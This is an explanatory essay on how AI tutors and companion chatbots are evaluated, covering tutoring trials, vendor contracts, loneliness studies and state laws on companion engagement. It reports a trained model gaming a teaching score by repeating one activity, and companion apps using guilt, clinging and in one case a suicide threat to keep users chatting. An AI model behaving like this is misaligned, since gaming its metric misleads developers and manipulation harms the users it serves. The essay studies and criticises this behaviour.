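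Google's LearnLM models barely helped the simulated student in the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, but they seem to have been useful to real students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students who chatted with LearnLM did at least as well on every learning outcome as those who chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors supervised the model and could rewrite any message before sending it, so the trial doesn't show what LearnLM would achieve alone.

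The largest of these tests with people changed which problems students practised but gave everyone the same chatbot. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed results for 770 students. The chatbot was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students got a fixed series of problems that went from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling from their serious attempts at each problem and the quality of their questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many possible series of problems, assigned the first problem of the best one, and updated its estimates once the student had solved it.

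On a written exam without devices, the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The data are compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The personalised and comparison groups completed nearly the same number of problems, so a company that counted finished exercises would have seen little difference.

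The students with personalised problems spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, which statistically accounts for nearly the whole gain. The extra work may not have caused the gain, because Chung and colleagues did not assign study time at random. Their algorithm never saw the final exam results during the course. It used a running estimate of mastery, calibrated in a pilot the previous summer, and the exam provided an independent check on that estimate.

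### A teaching score that rewarded repetition

Because exam results take months, developers may prefer to score the teaching itself. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested what happens when such a score becomes the target. They wrote 2,000 short descriptions of invented learners and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan five activities for each. For each activity, Gemini made five choices from a menu, such as how much support to give or how complex the content should be. The researchers scored each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner, using tables based on well-known theories of learning, and averaged each plan's 25 scores. Gemini's plans averaged +0.29.

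They then trained another model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices, using 589 of the learners as examples. On the 30 learners for whom Gemini had done worst, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42. Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the old and new plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which had changed, and their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Eight unchanged plans got 4.39 the first time and 4.51 the second, so the raters hadn't become stricter.

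The metric scored each activity as if it were the learner's first. Suppose guided practice scores 0.6 for a certain beginner, an explanation 0.4 and independent work 0.1:

| Plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explanation, guided practice three times, independent work | 0.46 |
| Guided practice five times | 0.60 |

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so unless two options tie, the highest-scoring plan repeats the highest-scoring activity five times, however accurate the individual scores are. The trained model repeated a single activity five times for every learner, including 200 it hadn't seen before. On one of the five choices, the type of mental task, it also gave all 200 the same option, repeated practice. Its score on that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall average rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because gains on the other choices outweighed the drop.

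Repetition probably explains only part of the fall in ratings. Raters who complained about monotony gave the new plans 2.2 on average, but those who didn't mention it gave them only 3.2. Raters could also see the trained model's descriptions of the activities, almost all of which it had copied from a bank of 100 stock phrases that weren't specific to the learner. Nobody rated Qwen's plans from before the training, although they closely resembled Gemini's in score and variety.

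The experiment also doesn't show what students would have learned, because nobody taught from the plans. The raters were graduate students, not practising teachers, and at the start they had rated Gemini's lowest- and highest-scoring plans about equally. Their judgment is another proxy for learning, though they could notice when a plan was dull.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried to repair the metric by assuming that the learner makes progress during the plan. Repetition was then no longer the best strategy in most cases, but the new plans still scored 0.07 higher than the originals. An exam at the end of a real course doesn't have this flaw, because five identical lessons raise the score only by as much as the student learns from them. The researchers recommend that developers who have to use a teaching score work out in advance what a perfect score would look like. Doing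 so here would have revealed the problem before training.

### Paying vendors for results

Schools have traditionally paid vendors the same amount whether or not their products worked, Klein (2026) notes in Education Week. In outcomes-based contracting, part of the payment depends on what students achieve. Schools then judge the product at the end of the school year, while companies that pay customer service vendors for each resolved conversation judge it at the end of each chat.

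Lu, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Contract?*, compared 19 such contracts with 104 ordinary ones. All 19 named measurable goals and tied pay to them, whereas only 4% of the same vendors' contracts with other districts tied pay to results. A typical outcomes-based contract settles four things:

- *Who takes part.* One contract covers third and fourth graders with low reading scores, which keeps the vendor from choosing the easiest students.
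- *The goal.* Both sides agree on a test and on how much growth counts as success.
- *Use.* The district promises to get students to their sessions, and the contract can make payment depend on whether they attend enough of them.
- *Pay at risk.* A standard for these contracts recommends at least 40% of the total value. A "rate card" lists what the vendor earns at each level of results.

Suppose a district buys tutoring for 100 students at $1,000 each, with 40% of the payment dependent on results and a minimum of 30 sessions per student. The vendor is guaranteed $60,000 and earns another $400 for each student who reaches the goal. If 80 students attend enough sessions and 50 of them succeed, it earns $80,000. If the 20 students who missed the minimum count as failures, the vendor can lose up to $8,000 because the school didn't send them. If the district has to pay the $400 for each of them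 anyway, it spends $8,000 on tutoring that didn't happen.

The goal also has to be one students wouldn't reach without help. One contract made half its value depend on a standard test and treated growth of 50 to 65 as adequate. If these numbers are growth percentiles, which compare students with others who started at the same level, about half of students would reach 50 without tutoring.

The same doubt applies to the overall success rate, because without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of the achieved outcomes the vendors brought about. The *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) from the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, a nonprofit that promotes the practice, states that 56% of contracted outcomes were achieved, up from 50% when there were only five contracts. The Center reports that by 2025 there were 46 contracts worth $28 million, with 42% of that value at risk.

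### The first evaluation

Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation WestEd, did look for comparison groups in a study for the Center. They followed eight districts in four states from August 2024 to March 2026. According to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?*, the researchers compared students just below a cutoff score, who received tutoring or software, with similar students just above it, who didn't.

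This worked for only four of the ten programmes they had hoped to evaluate. In the other six, schools had filled empty places with stronger students, or eligible students hadn't attended. Three of the four produced measurable gains, and the fourth had lasted only about two months. In one of the successful programmes, second graders who used an AI reading tutor were substantially more likely to reach proficiency, but older children who used it did no better than their comparison group.

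These results are stronger evidence for the tutoring programmes than for the contracts. The students above the cutoff got no tutoring, so the comparison can't show whether the same tutoring would have worked as well under an ordinary contract. Each district also received about $80,000 worth of coaching from the Center, or about 13% of an average contract in 2025. This coaching may be why schools tracked attendance more closely. The Center is now testing support that costs less than $10,000. Total spending seemed similar to that under traditional contracts, and some vendors reported losing money.

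Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb (2025), in *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, show more clearly how the contracts change daily work, drawing on 23 interviews across nine districts and seven tutoring companies. Districts and vendors met regularly to review data and fix problems such as trouble logging on. One company reported hitting 178 of its 185 targets. But the participating district leaders were all enthusiasts who had volunteered, and one of them still compared learning to write a rate card to rocket science.

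Vendors worried about losing pay because of errors in the tests and things they couldn't control, like field trips and broken internet connections. Small companies have more reason to worry. If each student has an even chance of reaching the goal, a company with 30 students will usually see between 10 and 20 succeed, so its bonus can vary by a third in either direction through luck. For a company with 3,000 students, luck changes the bonus by less than 4%.

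Paying by results can also influence which students get attention. If a vendor earns $400 for each student who passes a threshold, it has more reason to tutor a student who needs two more points than one who needs fifteen. Choosing a narrow target group or paying for partial progress reduces this problem, but neither prevents cramming. The contracts that Lu and colleagues studied ran for a single school year, so a vendor would earn the same whether students kept a skill or lost it by September.

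### Delay, noise and testing

An unaided exam on new problems removes the main weakness of counting finished exercises, because students can't use answers they copied from a tutor. But the exam is much less practical for everyday decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Taipei, a company would need about 1,400 students, or somewhat fewer if it adjusted for their earlier scores. It would then wait five months for the result, long enough for Cursor to run its five-hour training cycle about 700 times.

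Good exams are also expensive. Chung and colleagues held theirs in person and hired outside graders. Schools lose teaching time to every extra test. A vendor whose pay depends on a test has a reason to drill students on whatever it covers, which was the original objection to paying teachers by test scores. Writing new questions each year makes it harder to teach the answers, but it doesn't stop the vendor from neglecting skills the exam leaves out.

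A company could keep adjusting its tutor using measures that are available sooner than exam results, such as how many serious attempts students make, and use exams to check whether those measures still predict learning. The exams would need to include questions that weren't in the practice material, and some students should retake them after the holidays. A district could hold back part of a vendor's bonus until the retake results are in, though a small vendor might then need a larger fixed payment to cover its costs over the summer.

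## Companionship and everyday use, where completion leaves effects unrecorded

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer companions that play friends, partners or mentors. The conversation is often the whole purpose, so there is no task to mark as done, and no test of the result like the one a school can give a tutor's students on fractions. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour after a bad day may feel comforted, or may have put off calling a friend, and the app's records would be the same. Makers tend to rely on what they can count. Microsoft judged XiaoIce by conversation turns, and Chai trained its bots on whether users kept talking.

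In a companion app, the closest thing to task completion is the user saying goodbye. A user who writes "I think I'll log off now" has had enough for the moment, and the app can either end the conversation or try to persuade them to stay.

### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an audit of six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the researchers exchanged four messages with a companion, said goodbye and saved the reply. Two of them then checked each reply for six tactics, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the companion would suffer.

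| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. Chai has the lowest rate of the other five, even though it has openly trained for engagement, so a company's interest in engagement doesn't predict how often its bots cling to users. The audit also can't show whether a company asked for this behaviour, training rewarded it, or the model is imitating possessive characters in fiction.

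To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or in one of five manipulative ways, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye in a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale up to 100.

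| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

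The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to messages. The most effective reply added 82 seconds to the conversation. Some people stayed out of curiosity and others wrote back out of anger or politeness, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. A metric based on conversation length would count replies such as "You can't stop me" as engagement.

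Measuring retention would discourage some of these tactics, since three of the five replies made people significantly more inclined to quit. But the hint about one more thing, which kept people longest, did not significantly increase their inclination to quit, so a company that tested for both length and retention would probably keep it. The ratings come from people who imagined using an app, and attached users might react differently.

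For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common such behaviour is. Some people leave once they recognise the tactics, and a participant quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had started to move away from character chatbots after learning about manipulative goodbyes.

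A company could treat the goodbye as the end of the task and penalize the companion for every message it sends afterward. This would remove the reward for all five tactics. However, in the researchers' data from three apps, only about a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving. A companion trained this way could also learn to raise its "one more thing" before the user mentions leaving.

### Heavy use and loneliness

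A polite goodbye doesn't show whether the conversation was good for the user. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use among 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, discuss impersonal topics or talk about whatever they liked.

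Neither assignment had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. When the research first came out, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) described some differences, such as more loneliness with personal conversations, but the paper's current abstract reports none from the assigned conditions.

The same trial produced the well-known finding that, in every group, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use. One of them, Cathy Mengying Fang, warned in an article on the MIT Media Lab website against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't detect any harm or benefit that all the groups shared.

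Trials comparing chatbot users with other people have produced conflicting results on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But a trial of that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. A four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults, reported by Fortune (2026), found that talking to chatbots may leave people lonelier, even though participants thought the conversations went better than they would have with a person. A rating at the end of each chat would have recorded only their good impression of the conversation.

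### Two weeks without AI

Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, for which completion seems a natural measure. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such use affects people's social lives. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. For 84.4% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

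The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new ChatGPT messages from any device. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group (β = −0.10 standard deviations, p = 0.03), an effect that would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The group also saw people in person more often (β = 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more socially supported (β = 0.10 standard deviations). They didn't spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the gap between the two groups grew as the days passed. Working time didn't change measurably.

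Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who can't ask an assistant ask somebody else, and that these small exchanges help maintain relationships. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. However, only 7.7% of the fourteen-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking company in general, 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change in social life. A statistical analysis linked more time socialising and more satisfying contact after one week to lower loneliness at the end, but the study didn't randomise either, so something else could explain the link.

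The main result has limits too:

- *Size.* The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.1. The data are compatible with anything from almost nothing to about 0.2.
- *Awareness.* Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and they reported their own loneliness. People who had given up AI for two weeks may have made a point of going out, or expected to feel better.
- *Dropout.* In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% in the fourteen-day group. An analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.
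- *Selection.* Only people willing to stop for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded those who valued AI most.

Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's mood or broader wellbeing. But among the 442 people who answered two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely (β = −0.16). That group also reported using AI less, although the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

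Suppose someone wants to make lentil soup and would once have phoned an aunt for the recipe. ChatGPT provides a good one in a minute, and the soup turns out well. The session was short, the task is complete, and even a metric that tracked how the soup turned out would record a success, but none of these measures includes the missing phone call. Nobody has manipulated the user, who might reasonably make the same choice again, and any harm comes from many such choices together.

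Time spent wouldn't reveal the effect either. Giving up AI reduced loneliness no more for people who used it heavily each day than for those who used it lightly, but it helped more for people with older accounts. To find such an effect, a company has to compare randomly chosen groups on an outcome outside the product, such as loneliness. This needn't be expensive, since the bonuses for giving up AI for two weeks came to at most $24,480.

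### Laws against prolonging the conversation

California's early law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025, LegiScan), requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Unlike newer laws in Washington and Oregon, it doesn't restrict designs that prolong use, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes. A three-hour reminder doesn't address a plea that keeps a teenager chatting for another 82 seconds, or the habits of someone who chats for two hours every night.

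Washington's *ESHB 2225* targets such designs more directly. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Adults get only a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is artificial, according to the law firm Hunton.

Oregon comes closest to banning engagement as an objective. For minors, the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* targets rewards or affirmations whose purpose is "maximizing the time during which the user engages" with the companion. It also covers replies to users who want to leave. BillTrack50 summarises that part as a ban on simulated distress, which would cover a companion that says it needs the user but may not cover one that only hints it has one more thing to say, the tactic that worked best in the experiment. The law takes effect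 on 1 January 2027.

These rules forbid particular features and replies, but they don't appear to stop a company from choosing between two versions of a companion by session length. They could still discourage it, because the company would have to make sure the chosen version doesn't use a forbidden technique. Colorado's law goes a little further into how a chatbot works, requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent it from "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" with minors, as quoted in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The state's draft rules would consider whether the company had tested and monitored its safeguards. But the law targets dependence, and a company could pursue longer conversations without aiming for that.

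Ten of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare give minors extra protection, which generally includes limits on manipulative or maximised engagement. Such limits wouldn't have protected the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, who were all adults. Some bills go further:

- A Tennessee bill would make it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists it as having passed both houses in 2026.
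- A Virginia bill would curb emotional dependence for users of all ages. It passed the state senate in 2026 and carries over to 2027.
- California's governor vetoed a stricter bill for minors in 2025. Two successors had each passed one chamber when Public Citizen updated its list in 2026.

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year, and groups restrictions on encouraging users to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions under "user engagement optimization". If someone uses an assistant instead of phoning an aunt, and the assistant does nothing to prolong its use, none of these restrictions would bring back the call.

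### Later surveys and users' own goals

If neither length nor completion captures what matters, a company could ask people later how they are doing. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every language model provider offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. Volunteers would answer surveys days or weeks later about regret, progress towards their goals or satisfaction with life.

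One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, even though each answer would get a good rating.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train for the longer term:

1. Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective. This is the cheapest.
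2. Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward.
3. Follow people over time and reinforce the kinds of conversations that left them with less regret. This costs the most.

An obvious objection is that a company would be deciding how people should live. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode and can overrule the chatbot or switch back, and that the chatbot should explain its disagreement in terms of the user's own goals. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit both. They also point out that engagement targets already shape people's lives, though nobody has to defend those targets.

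The objection applies most to the easiest method, rewarding replies that encourage perspective-taking, because the company decides in advance what is good for the user. Someone leaving an abusive partner may need less perspective-taking. Asking users later, "Are you glad you had these conversations?" lets them judge for themselves. But a companion app that begs for love could also beg for a good answer, and people who depend on it may sincerely give one. Answers about life outside the app, such as how often people saw friends, are harder to inflate, but using them again relies on the company's view that seeing friends is good.

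Surveys are also too slow and imprecise to judge single replies. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on loneliness, a company would need about 3,100 answers, split between two versions of its product. That is easy for a service with millions of users, if those who answer resemble those who don't. The surveys would let the company compare versions a few times a year, while training continued to rely on faster signals. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys raise privacy concerns, and want them to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible.

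When users set their own goals, the company has less to decide. Someone might tell a companion, "Half an hour a day, and ask me on Sundays whether I've called my brother." The company could measure how often the user kept to the plan, and a conversation that ended after 25 minutes would count in the companion's favour. The user has to be able to change the plan, because half an hour may be too little in the week after a funeral. The companion shouldn't write the plan, since *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that goals written by AI can undermine people's motivation to pursue them. If the company's figures depended on goals met, it would also have a reason to make the companion suggest easy ones.

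A different approach is to build products that bring people together. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests letting a companion join conversations between partners, relatives or friends instead of competing with them for attention. Zhao and colleagues similarly want assistants to support contact between people. In everyday use this could become irritating, because someone who asks for a soup recipe probably doesn't want to be told to phone a relative.

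Anderson and colleagues would avoid that problem by keeping ordinary preference training for practical work, such as coding and looking things up, and using the wellbeing mode for personal matters. But the people in the deactivation experiment used ChatGPT mostly for practical work. A provider that surveyed only users of its wellbeing mode would miss people like them, so it would also need to survey a random sample of people who use the assistant for recipes and spreadsheets.
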